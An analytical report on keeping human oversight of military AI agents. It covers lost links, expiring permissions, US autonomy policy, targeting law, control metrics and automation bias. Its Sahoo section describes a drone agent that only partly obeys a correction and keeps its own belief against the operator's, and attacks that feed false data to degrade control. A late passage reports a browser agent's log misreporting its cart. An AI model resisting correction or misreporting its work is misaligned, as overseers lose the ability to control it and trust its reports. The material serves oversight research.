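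Richard and colleagues also argue that opacity and delegation give an operator less time to step in and more to supervise. They conclude that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight, but they leave how to test supervision to later research. A headquarters that prepares only for a complete loss of its display will miss most of these losses of oversight.

### How quickly an old picture loses value

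At 02:00 the link to the patrol boat fails. The officer's last picture shows the freighter on its declared course, with no other ship nearby. How long can anyone rely on that picture?

The simplest model assumes that conditions change at a constant rate, here 0.1 an hour, or once every ten hours on average. The probability that nothing has changed after t hours is then

P(t) = e^(−0.1t).

After five hours this is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. To find how long the picture stays good enough, the officer picks a required probability and solves for t. A requirement of 90 per cent gives t = −ln(0.9)/0.1 = 1.05 hours, so any authority that depends on the picture should end after about 63 minutes.

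| Required probability | Time limit at 0.1 changes an hour | Time limit at 0.5 changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 95% | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 63 minutes | 13 minutes |

The time limit runs from when the boat takes the picture, so if the picture was already 20 minutes old when it arrived, only 43 minutes are left. The calculation also assumes that the picture was right when it was taken. If it had a 92 per cent chance of being right, the 90 per cent requirement would allow only 13 minutes. Permissions often depend on several facts. If three separate facts can each change at a rate of 0.1 an hour, the rates add up to 0.3 and the limit falls to 21 minutes.

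The navy has to estimate the rate from observation. Suppose it watched similar ships for 200 hours and saw 20 changes. The estimate is then 0.1 changes an hour, but with so few changes the true rate could easily be 50 per cent higher, and the 90 per cent limit could be anywhere from about 40 to 100 minutes.

A constant rate is a poor assumption when change follows a timetable. If a ceasefire starts at midnight, a picture taken at 23:00 stays equally good until midnight and is then useless. The assumption is also poor when the change and the loss of contact have the same cause. An enemy who jams the boat is probably about to do something, so a rate measured on quiet nights no longer applies. If the rate is one change an hour, the 63 minutes become about six. The officer should therefore use the quiet-night rate only with good reason to think that the link failed by accident.

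### What the agent does while it is alone

Both sides first have to discover that they have lost contact, usually through a regular contact signal. The boat sends a short message every minute and the officer's console answers it, so either side can count missed exchanges. If 5 per cent of exchanges fail by chance, declaring contact lost after one miss would produce three false alarms an hour. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut this to about one in six days, but add two minutes' delay. Bad weather makes failures cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. An enemy can also use the transmissions to find the boat. A signal proves only that the program sending it is running. It is more informative if it includes the agent's last completed step and the number of sub-agents at work.

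If permissions expire on their own, the officer doesn't have to withdraw them from a boat they can't reach after contact is lost. Suppose the officer had approved warning shots if the freighter turned toward the coast. The approval has an end time, when separate software on the boat locks the gun. Permissions can last much longer where a mistake would do little harm, such as for taking photographs. The approval to use the agent at all could also expire, since Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions where testers can't show how an agent that changes while in service will behave.

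Letting authority expire has its own dangers. It may expire in the middle of an action that is worse left half done. An enemy who learns the time limit can disarm the boat by jamming it for 63 minutes. Officers who are tired of renewing permissions may start to issue them for a whole day, which defeats the purpose of a short limit. Automatic renewal would be worse still, because the authority would continue without anyone checking whether it should.

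When its authority has run out, the agent can return to base or hold where it is. Returning may lead the enemy to the base, and if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, the agent may not find its way. Holding can also be dangerous. A boat that stops in a shipping lane at night can cause a collision, a circling drone eventually runs out of fuel, and a lorry that stops on a bridge traps everyone behind it. A software agent that halts halfway through changing a network's access rules may lock out the people who could repair the network. Planners therefore have to choose a safe place or state for each stage of a mission, and the agent may need permission to continue until it gets there.

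The agent could instead continue with approved tasks only. The patrol boat would keep following and photographing the freighter with its gun locked, so the coalition would still know where the ship was when contact returned. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a version of this in which a missed or unconfirmed checkpoint restricts a military agent to reversible actions. But a harmless task can become harmful. Following a freighter on the open sea is routine, but following it into another country's waters could start a diplomatic crisis. The agent shouldn't judge for itself whether a step is still part of the approved task. Separate software can check simple limits, such as the boat's position, its speed and whether the gun has power.

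While the link is down, a recorder that the agent can't alter should store what the sensors received and what the agent did. The recorder can't stop the agent from acting wrongly during the outage. The record may also be lost if the boat sinks, and it should be encrypted in case the enemy captures it. A long outage produces more material than anyone can review right away, so when the link returns, the officer should first check any action that needed approval and any limit the boat crossed. The officer should unlock the gun and restore the agent's full authority only after these checks, because nobody was watching the agent during the outage.

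### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on weapons that may lose contact with their operators is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that it revised the earlier policy without radically changing it and was inadequate to the risks.

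The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only what an operator has selected, which can be a single target or a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a class, such as "enemy patrol boats".

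The directive requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that engage targets without further operator input.

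The current directive has no separate rule for lost communications. Its definition of failure lists degraded communications and jamming as possible causes, along with software errors, decoys and cyberattacks, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Under the definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not require the system to avoid engaging altogether.

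The closest thing to a rule is the requirement that a weapon complete its engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". With the link down, it can't obtain input, so it has to stop. However, a weapon that loses contact but can still keep within its limits may carry on under this clause.

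Under the definitions, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed also has an autonomous mode, so the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't cover it. It needs senior review unless another exemption applies. One such exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against other equipment. No operator is aboard such a vehicle, so supervision depends on the link. If the link fails, the weapon may fire with nobody able to stop it, even though its approval relied on that supervision.

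Most of the agents the department uses fall outside the directive, which excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not have covered the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, or the coalition's patrol boat without its gun. To approve fielding under the directive, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in a weapon's environment, data and use. A 2021 memo calls for real-time monitoring of AI projects more widely, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of ten projects, told KJZZ it was "not a department instruction". Officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles.

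On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and no revision of the 2023 version appears to have been published. CSIS wants the update to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Just Security argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the existing categories. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but NOTUS reports that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

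A less public change, in targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, may matter more for observation. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development. At present, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. A system that needs a person to start each action waits when the link fails, but one that a person only monitors can keep acting with nobody watching.

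### Permissions fixed beforehand

If nobody will be able to give orders during the mission, a commander can give them before it starts. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls such an order an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives to say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

Devitt is mainly concerned with tempo. An autonomous system that answers a missile or a cyberattack acts too fast for anyone to follow. An undersea vehicle on a long patrol acts so rarely that nobody can stay attentive, and a swarm does too many things at once. Commanders can't realistically think carefully during these missions, so she wants them to do it beforehand. They would work with the system in exercises and in simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones. Then they would write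 a contract that sets out what the system may do, which investigators could examine if something went wrong. The same method suits a boat that may lose its communications link, although Devitt doesn't specify the legal or operational limits that any particular contract would need.

For the patrol boat, such a directive might read: "Until 04:00, follow the freighter at two miles and photograph any vessel that comes alongside. Do not cross the twelve-mile line. Fire warning shots only if the freighter turns toward the coast, and not after 03:00. In any other situation, keep your distance and record."

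The objection to instructions written in advance is that circumstances change. At 02:40 the freighter turns toward the coast because its engine room is on fire. The condition for warning shots is met, but the commander who wrote it would never have wanted the boat to fire on a ship in distress. Advance care directives have the same weakness, since a patient may write one years before an illness they couldn't imagine. But a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient's situation is different and call the family, whereas the patrol boat has only the agent to recognise that the freighter is in distress.

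Redrafting the directive would not fully answer the objection. On the account of moral responsibility that Devitt uses, people are responsible for the consequences of a decision only if they could reasonably have foreseen them. The directive was meant to make someone responsible for the shots, and it fails to do so if the commander could not have foreseen the fire. One answer is that a commander can always foresee that something unforeseen will happen, and is therefore responsible for how long the permission lasts and for what the boat does in situations the directive doesn't mention. This answer is convincing for a directive that lasts an hour and defaults to keeping away, but much less convincing for one that lets a submarine drone attack ships for a month.

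More detailed directives help only up to a point. The commander could add an exception for ships on fire, but the agent might mistake a smoke generator for a fire, or the freighter's crew might start a fire on purpose. Each exception also makes the directive harder for the commander to understand. A simpler protection is to ban the agent, during any loss of contact, from taking the few actions where a mistake would be worst.

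### Jamming and the case for autonomy

Many soldiers would object that these restrictions disable the agent just when they need it. Jamming is most likely in a serious fight, and the enemy can use it to send home any weapon that returns whenever it loses contact.

The war in Ukraine strengthens this argument. CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and that most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of them crash or drift off course. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 argues in War on the Rocks that the war showed AI-enabled weapons are necessary because of these lost links. Autonomy could also reduce the number of people needed, since CSIS estimates that a single drone strike takes a team of three to six.

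It is less clear how far either side has gone. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but it also calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous and says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It describes narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, as routine in Ukraine. Weighing the benefit against the risk requires knowing how many attacks jamming defeats and how often a drone that continues alone hits the wrong target, but CSIS gives no figures for either.

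The evidence from Ukraine supports some kinds of autonomy much better than others. If an operator selects a tank and the link fails 30 seconds before impact, a drone that finishes the attack is carrying out a human decision that is half a minute old. Even if conditions changed six times an hour, there would be a 95 per cent chance that they had not changed since that decision. Under Directive 3000.09 this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the operator selected the target. Letting a drone find its way home without satellite navigation is even easier to justify, because it involves no use of force.

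If a drone loses contact and then looks for a new target, however, no person has seen what it is about to attack. The jammer may also be feeding false signals to its sensors, and nobody can correct the drone. An enemy who knew that jamming made the drone choose its own targets could deliberately jam it near decoys or a column of refugees. Jamming doesn't always force armies to rely on this kind of autonomy. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't interrupt, although the fibre limits their range and can snag.

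CSIS wants US forces to start experimenting with autonomy in their own exercises, which could supply some of the missing numbers. A force could jam its own drones over a range containing targets, decoys and civilian vehicles, and count what each drone attacked after it lost contact.

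## Limits on acting before a report is confirmed

Even when the link works and an officer is at the console, someone has to decide how likely a claim must be before anyone acts on it. Boarding a freighter requires much more certainty than following it, and a short calculation gives a threshold for each.

### A threshold for each action

Let p be the chance that the claim is true. B is the benefit of acting on a true claim and H is the harm of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so on average it is better than doing nothing if

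pB > (1 − p)H, which means p > H / (H + B).

Suppose that boarding an innocent freighter, which risks a gunfight and a diplomatic crisis, does 50 times as much harm as boarding a smuggler does good. With H = 50 and B = 1, the officer needs a probability of at least 50/51, or about 98 per cent, that the ship is a smuggler before boarding it. Following an innocent ship only wastes fuel and annoys its owner. If that harm is a tenth of the benefit of following a smuggler, the officer needs a probability of only 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, to follow the ship.

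| Evidence about the freighter | Chance of prohibited cargo | Follow (9%) | Board (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent flags it, a second clears it | 2% | No | No |
| One agent flags it | 15% | Yes | No |
| Two flag it, one-fifth of false alarms shared | 41% | Yes | No |
| Two flag it, errors independent | 77% | Yes | No |
| Three flag it, one-fifth of false alarms shared | 42% | Yes | No |
| Three flag it, errors independent | 98.3% | Yes | Just |

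The last two rows describe the same three reports. An officer who wrongly assumed the agents' errors were independent would board a ship that was probably innocent.

The harm of a mistaken boarding (H) and the benefit of a correct one (B) are matters of judgment. Another officer might set the harm at 20 or 200 times the benefit instead of 50, which would move the threshold to 95 or 99.5 per cent. If the chance that boarding is correct is 98.3 per cent, the decision depends on which figure is used. But rough figures are often enough to rule out an action. If the chance is 42 per cent, boarding is wrong unless the harm is less than about three-quarters of the benefit.

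The formula compares an action only with doing nothing. If the officer can also follow the ship, boarding has to be better than following. Suppose that following a smuggler achieves half as much as boarding it, and following an innocent ship causes 0.05 units of harm on the same scale. Compared with following, boarding then adds 0.5 to the benefit and 49.95 to the harm, which raises the threshold from 98 to 99 per cent.

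Some lawyers distrust this kind of arithmetic in war. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces "quantification logics" in targeting from the Vietnam War to present AI systems. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds can steer commanders toward the machine's choices. The danger is greatest when software applies a threshold that the commander never chose. Writing down H and B at least lets someone object to them, but a commander who can't defend both numbers shouldn't rely on the percentage calculated from them.

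### When another report is worth waiting for

Waiting for a report is pointless if nothing it could contain would change what the officer does. Suppose two agents with partly shared errors have flagged the freighter, so the chance of prohibited cargo is 41 per cent. To reach the boarding threshold, the officer needs a further report with a likelihood ratio of about 71. Even if a third agent's errors were completely independent, its flag would have a ratio of at most 18 and raise the chance only to 93 per cent, so the officer needn't wait for it before deciding whether to board.

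Waiting for an inspector's records from the port of loading could be worthwhile. If inspectors find 90 per cent of prohibited cargo and wrongly report it on one innocent ship in 200, a report of prohibited cargo would have a likelihood ratio of 180 and would raise the chance that the freighter is carrying it to just over 99 per cent. The freighter is two days from port and the coalition can follow it until then, so the coalition would lose very little by waiting.

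Waiting can also improve a decision about a minor action, such as following a ship. The first agent flags 90 smugglers and 495 innocent ships out of 10,000. If each smuggler followed counts as 1 and each innocent ship followed as −0.1, following them all has a net value of 90 − 49.5 = 40.5. If the navy waits for the second agent and follows only the ships that both flag, it follows 81 smugglers and 115 innocent ships, for a net value of 69.5. Waiting is better unless more than about a third of those 81 smugglers would get away during the delay. The second agent needs only seconds, so the navy should wait.

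If a fast boat will arrive in eight minutes and warning shots would still work when it is a mile away, the officer can wait six minutes with almost no added risk, but the risk then rises suddenly. The officer should first work out the last moment when acting would still be useful, then ask for every check that can finish before it.

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes NATO's attacks on a convoy in Yugoslavia on 14 April 1999. After several attacks, planners began to doubt that the convoy was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes while a slower, steadier aircraft checked the convoy. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off the attacks. The check prevented further harm, but it would have prevented more if the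 same doubt had led planners to make it before the first attack.

### The legal duty to verify a target

In war, an officer cannot rely on calculation alone to decide how certain to be before attacking. Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, restricts attacks that could harm civilians. Its Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military.

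The duty does not require certainty, and a person who takes every feasible precaution in good faith may still make a mistake. But Quéguiner writes that an attacker in doubt must get more information before attacking, and that bombing on mere suspicion violates the law. If time has passed since the planning, the attacker must also check that the information is still current, which applies to a target entry as old as the one for the school in Minab.

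The formula could allow an attack that the law forbids. If a commander thought that destroying a missile launcher was worth four times the harm of hitting a civilian building, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and most of the attacks it allowed could hit civilian buildings. For attacks, then, H / (H + B) can only add a limit to those the law already sets, and a probability above it does not by itself permit an attack.

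The duty to verify falls on planners and on whoever decides to attack. Those who carry out the attack must also suspend or cancel it if they learn that the target is not military, so a pilot who sees a protective emblem on a supposed command post can't just follow orders. Quéguiner adds that intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and that planners are responsible if they use reliable intelligence incompetently or in bad faith. If an AI agent supplies the target, the people who chose to rely on the agent still have to verify the target.

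The United States is not a party to the protocol (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). But according to Sari (2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*), the duty to verify is also customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. The duty therefore covers target lists prepared with AI, even though Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only proposes targets.

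Article 57 covers the ship example less fully. Its detailed precautions apply to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy, and boarding a freighter need not involve violence. For operations at sea or in the air, the protocol requires "all reasonable" rather than "all feasible" precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, says the full rules still apply to attacks from the sea or air on land targets. So they would cover the missiles that struck the school.

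### What is feasible when a machine makes the report

"Feasible" usually means practicable, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. When Britain signed the protocol, it read the word as covering everything relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to let an army put its own convenience first. When it ratified the protocol, Britain added humanitarian considerations.

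*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) weighs the number of civilians a precaution would save against its military disadvantages. Giving an operator more time for each proposed target means fewer targets a day, and a stricter standard of accuracy lets more real targets escape. The comparison resembles the one for waiting, except that there is no legal standard for how much delay is justified to save a life.

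Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of targeting, not only a person's review of the machine's proposal. The stages are deciding what kinds of target are lawful, choosing how to recognise them, applying that method, and finding the particular person or building. An error at any of them can kill civilians. His main example is a disputed magazine report about Lavender, an Israeli system said to have given most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a cut-off as members of armed groups. The operator reportedly checked only that the person was male. If the report is right, whoever set the cut-off had decided, before any operator saw a name, how many civilians the system would wrongly propose.

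Others argue that the duty should include checking the machine itself. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that it should cover the machine's accuracy and reliability, and Sari counts assessing the reliability of information as part of verification, along with gathering the information, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object. Israel and some others reply that militaries verify AI-proposed targets in the wider targeting process, just as they would without AI. That is a good answer if the wider process includes evidence the AI did not supply, but not if later reviewers read only the AI's summary.

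The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Sari also disagree about when the duty to verify ends. The ICRC suggests that an operator must complete verification before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual object attacked, which nobody has identified at launch if the weapon will choose it later. On his view, the machine then does part of the checking. This description may be more accurate, but it makes the weapon's error rate part of the verification, and the commander needs to know that rate before launch.

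The hardest disagreement is about speed. According to Opinio Juris, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. A commander could reply that striking quickly also saves lives by destroying missiles before the enemy fires them. That argument is strong when the target is a launcher that has just come out of a tunnel, but weak when it is a building that has been in the database for years.

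Even at the pace of the Iran campaign, about 43 analysts on eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each target. Some targets would need far longer, or new pictures from an aircraft, but a government decides before the war how many analysts to employ and whether to measure how often the software is wrong. An army that had months to test a system on old cases can't plausibly say on the first day of a war that testing was not feasible.

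The duty can also be a reason to use AI. Quéguiner reads it as requiring the use of the most effective means reasonably available, but not the purchase of advanced technology. If a headquarters already has software that finds outdated target entries overnight, it would struggle to justify leaving the software unused.

A low error rate would not settle the legal question either. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for war crimes prosecutors wrote that a few failures don't show that precautions are generally inadequate if those precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases. But with 13,000 targets, a 99 per cent success rate still leaves 130 wrong ones. Quéguiner says investigators must examine the particular incident as well as the overall record.

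Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new rules exist. A halt would prevent the errors AI introduces, which nobody outside the military can measure, but it would also let through any errors AI would have caught. The public evidence doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

### Six measures of control

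In the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, published in 2026, Sahoo tries to specify what engineers should build into an agent, which these legal duties don't do. The framework includes the rule restricting agents to reversible actions after a missed checkpoint. He also lists six ways to lose control of an agent and proposes a metric for each, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Failure | Measure | Alert below |
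|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an order. | Match between intended and actual interpretation | 0.7 |
| It acknowledges a correction but changes little. | Actual change in behaviour divided by intended change, compared with a target | 0.6 |
| It keeps its own belief against the operator's. | 1 minus the largest gap in confidence, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.6 |
| Many small steps add up to something irreversible. | Share of an "irreversibility budget" left | 0.3 |
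| The operator's picture of the agent is out of date. | Time since the last confirmed checkpoint, scaled against a maximum | 0.5 |
| Agents treat one another as threats and stop responding. | Share of agents that respond and follow orders | 0.7 |

The control quality score is the lowest of the six scores, so high scores on the other five can't offset a low one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander watches more closely. Between 0.4 and 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only hold position and protect themselves, and they need explicit approval for anything else. Below 0.2, they go to a prearranged safe state, such as returning to base. Separate software enforces these limits by locking the agents' tools.

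The system measures belief divergence as the largest difference between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any important claim. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that a freighter carries weapons and the operator is 15 per cent sure, the gap is 0.75. With a maximum allowed gap of 1, the score is 0.25, and the agent may do little more than hold its position.

The budget gives every action a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for an action such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. The commander sets a limit on the total for the mission. When the agent reaches that limit, it must stop and ask for authority to continue. A group of agents also shares a limit, so that many small actions by different agents can't add up unnoticed.

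If an agent resists correction, the commander can order a belief reset. A partial reset returns the disputed claims to a neutral starting point and has the agent rebuild them from sources the operator approves. A full reset does this for all of the agent's beliefs. An audit then uses provenance tags to find the bad source and warn the other agents.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight drones watching a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5, the group has a budget of 25, and the operator confirms their state every 15 minutes. The three measures left out of the table never fall below 0.80 in his figures.

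| Minute | Event | Correction | Belief | Budget left | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts. | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data. | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone only partly obeys a correction. | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's disputed beliefs. | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | The operator confirms a scheduled checkpoint. | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.86 |

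The false data suggest a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones accept it. The commander orders more frequent checkpoints and sends the three a harmless test instruction to see whether they still respond. Five minutes later the commander tells all the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply, but the third, which has collected more of the false evidence, moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls below 0.6, and separate software limits every drone to reversible actions. After the reset the score recovers, and by minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

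Sahoo invented this scenario and reports no trial of the framework, so the scenario shows how the parts are meant to fit together but is not evidence that they would work. He says the measures still need calibrating.

The figures also don't quite fit the formulas. At minute 28 the drone's correction ratio is 0.4 and its correction score is 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With that target, the opening ratio of 0.92 should give a correction score of 1, the formula's maximum, and the overall score should start at 0.95. The other correction scores fit a target of 1. If the target were 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the edge of the level where drones may only hold position.

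The choice of target matters, even if it looks like a slip in a table. With a target of 0.6, the correction alert goes off only when an agent carries out less than 36 per cent of what it was told to do. The drone in the scenario ignored most of an order without setting off that alert, and was restricted only because the belief gap happened to be slightly worse. If the drone had believed the commander and still disobeyed, the score would have been 0.67 and the response would have been closer monitoring.

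The recovery at minute 45 is also unexplained. An overall score of 0.86 requires at least 86 per cent of the budget to remain, but only 71 per cent remained at minute 33, and spending can only reduce it. Someone must have topped it up, which the framework allows a commander to do. The higher score could give the impression that topping up the budget undoes what the drones have already done, but it doesn't.

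### Whose belief, and which actions

Measuring the belief gap would require officers to enter a probability for every important claim and update it as reports arrived. With five claims for each of eight drones, an officer would have to keep 40 numbers current while running the mission. Officers also use numbers differently. One of Samet's captains took "possibly true" to mean 40 per cent, and another took it to mean 80 per cent. That gap of 0.4 would be enough to bring the belief score down to its alert level with no agent involved. An officer who copied the agent's number to save time would get a perfect score.

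Even an honest measurement of the belief gap would detect disagreement rather than error. The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship apparently accepted the chatbot's answer, so the gap would have been close to zero and given no warning. Suppose instead that an agent had found the 2019 remarks about the site in Minab and was 90 per cent sure the site was no longer military, while planners relying on the official database put that chance at 5 per cent. The gap of 0.85 would send the agent to its safe state. If the planners then ordered a reset, the agent would rebuild its belief from approved sources, probably including the database that was wrong.

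Sahoo's framework has a partial safeguard in requiring an agent that disagrees to say so and show its evidence. A planner who read the 2019 remarks might have stopped the strike. The belief gap would therefore be more useful as a reason for both sides to recheck their evidence before anyone attacks. A reset would come only after somebody had found a bad source.

The reset also needs a better starting point than "neutral", which Sahoo doesn't define. If it means 50 per cent, the agent would put the chance that a ship carries prohibited cargo far above the actual rate of 1 per cent, and well above the 9 per cent needed to follow the ship. The agent should return to the base rate, or to what it believed before the bad source arrived.

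Scoring small actions for irreversibility is even harder. Between minutes 23 and 28, actions such as moving and sending data reduced the share of the budget left from 0.88 to 0.71. For a single drone with a budget of 5 units, that is 0.85 units, while transmitting permission to release a weapon uses only 1. A drone with a full budget could transmit that permission five times before the budget alone stopped it, so the most serious actions need a separate ban or their own approval, however much of the budget remains.

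The harm an action can do also depends on who receives its results. Even a two-line report that the sender can correct a minute later can do harm if others act on it first. The report about the Chinese ship led others to launch aircraft. A fixed risk rating for "send report" would be too high for routine weather and much too low for a claim about nuclear cargo. A headquarters could instead base the rating on the most serious action the report proposes.

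An enemy could also exploit the controls, an attack Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance." False data could lower the score until the drones stop working, or make a good sensor look compromised so that a reset erases accurate beliefs. He suggests concealing the exact thresholds and varying them within approved ranges. That would make an attack harder to plan, but the commander would also find it harder to predict when the drones will stop.

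A navy could test the simpler parts first. It can check whether a drone moved its camera when ordered, and it can lock a weapon with separate software, without knowing what anyone believes. Exercises to test the belief measures should include cases where false data misleads only the drones, only the commander, and both. Sahoo's scenario covers only the first case, in which the commander is right.

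## What human reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes. In medicine, aviation and office software, researchers have watched people approve such mistakes while the evidence against them was available. In Sahoo's imagined river crossing, by contrast, the commander notices that three drones have accepted false data and overrules them.

### What it takes to say no

Suppose an agent reports to the officer of the watch that a freighter is carrying prohibited cargo and recommends boarding it. To reject this for a good reason, the officer needs time to investigate, evidence that did not come through the agent, enough knowledge of shipping and of the agent to judge that evidence, and the authority to refuse.

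In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish set out a similar list from NATO research. Its six dimensions, each a matter of degree, include time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and freedom to choose among all the available actions. When a person has too little of them, diplomats call the result nominal human control, meaning that someone is present mainly to satisfy a policy.

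Approval becomes routine in different ways, depending on whether the officer lacks time, independent evidence, knowledge or authority. An officer without time reads only the recommendation. One without independent evidence may spend ten minutes on the case, but only rereads the agent's own account. One who knows little about cargo can't tell a suspicious pump from an ordinary one. An officer can also lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. If officers have to explain a delay to an admiral when they reject a recommendation, but don't have to explain an approval, an officer with doubts will probably approve.

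The approval record won't show whether an officer checked a recommendation or approved it unread. If an agent is right 98 times in 100, an officer who approves everything unread is also right 98 times. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit, so they want commands to record rejections and the reasons for them. In their scenario of a system that reassigns military units, the software sets the pace of recommendations, and officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest.

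Experience with a good agent can make review worse. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) report from interviews with 14 experts in security, intelligence and AI that operators review outputs less critically as agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when the machines fail. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers train models partly on human responses and careless approvals could reinforce poor work in later models.

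### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms for signs of cancer, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

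All the reviewers could see the image, which gave them independent evidence, and they had the training to read it. Experience helped, but the best group still got more than half of these images wrong. Real systems make fewer mistakes than the one in the experiment, so reviewers who rarely see an error may be even less ready for the next one, although a system with a better record also deserves more trust.

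An earlier study of security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also mattered. The participants were ordinary adults, so the study doesn't give an error rate for trained officers. But it suggests that a short introductory course could be risky, because it may move people from suspicion to overconfidence.

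### People who supervise agents

An agent's overseer may have to check dozens of steps, whereas a radiologist checks one grade against one image. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied such oversight with an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology firm each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing recipes, and comparing the price of aquarium passes with day tickets. Excluding runs that hit time limits or technical faults, 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

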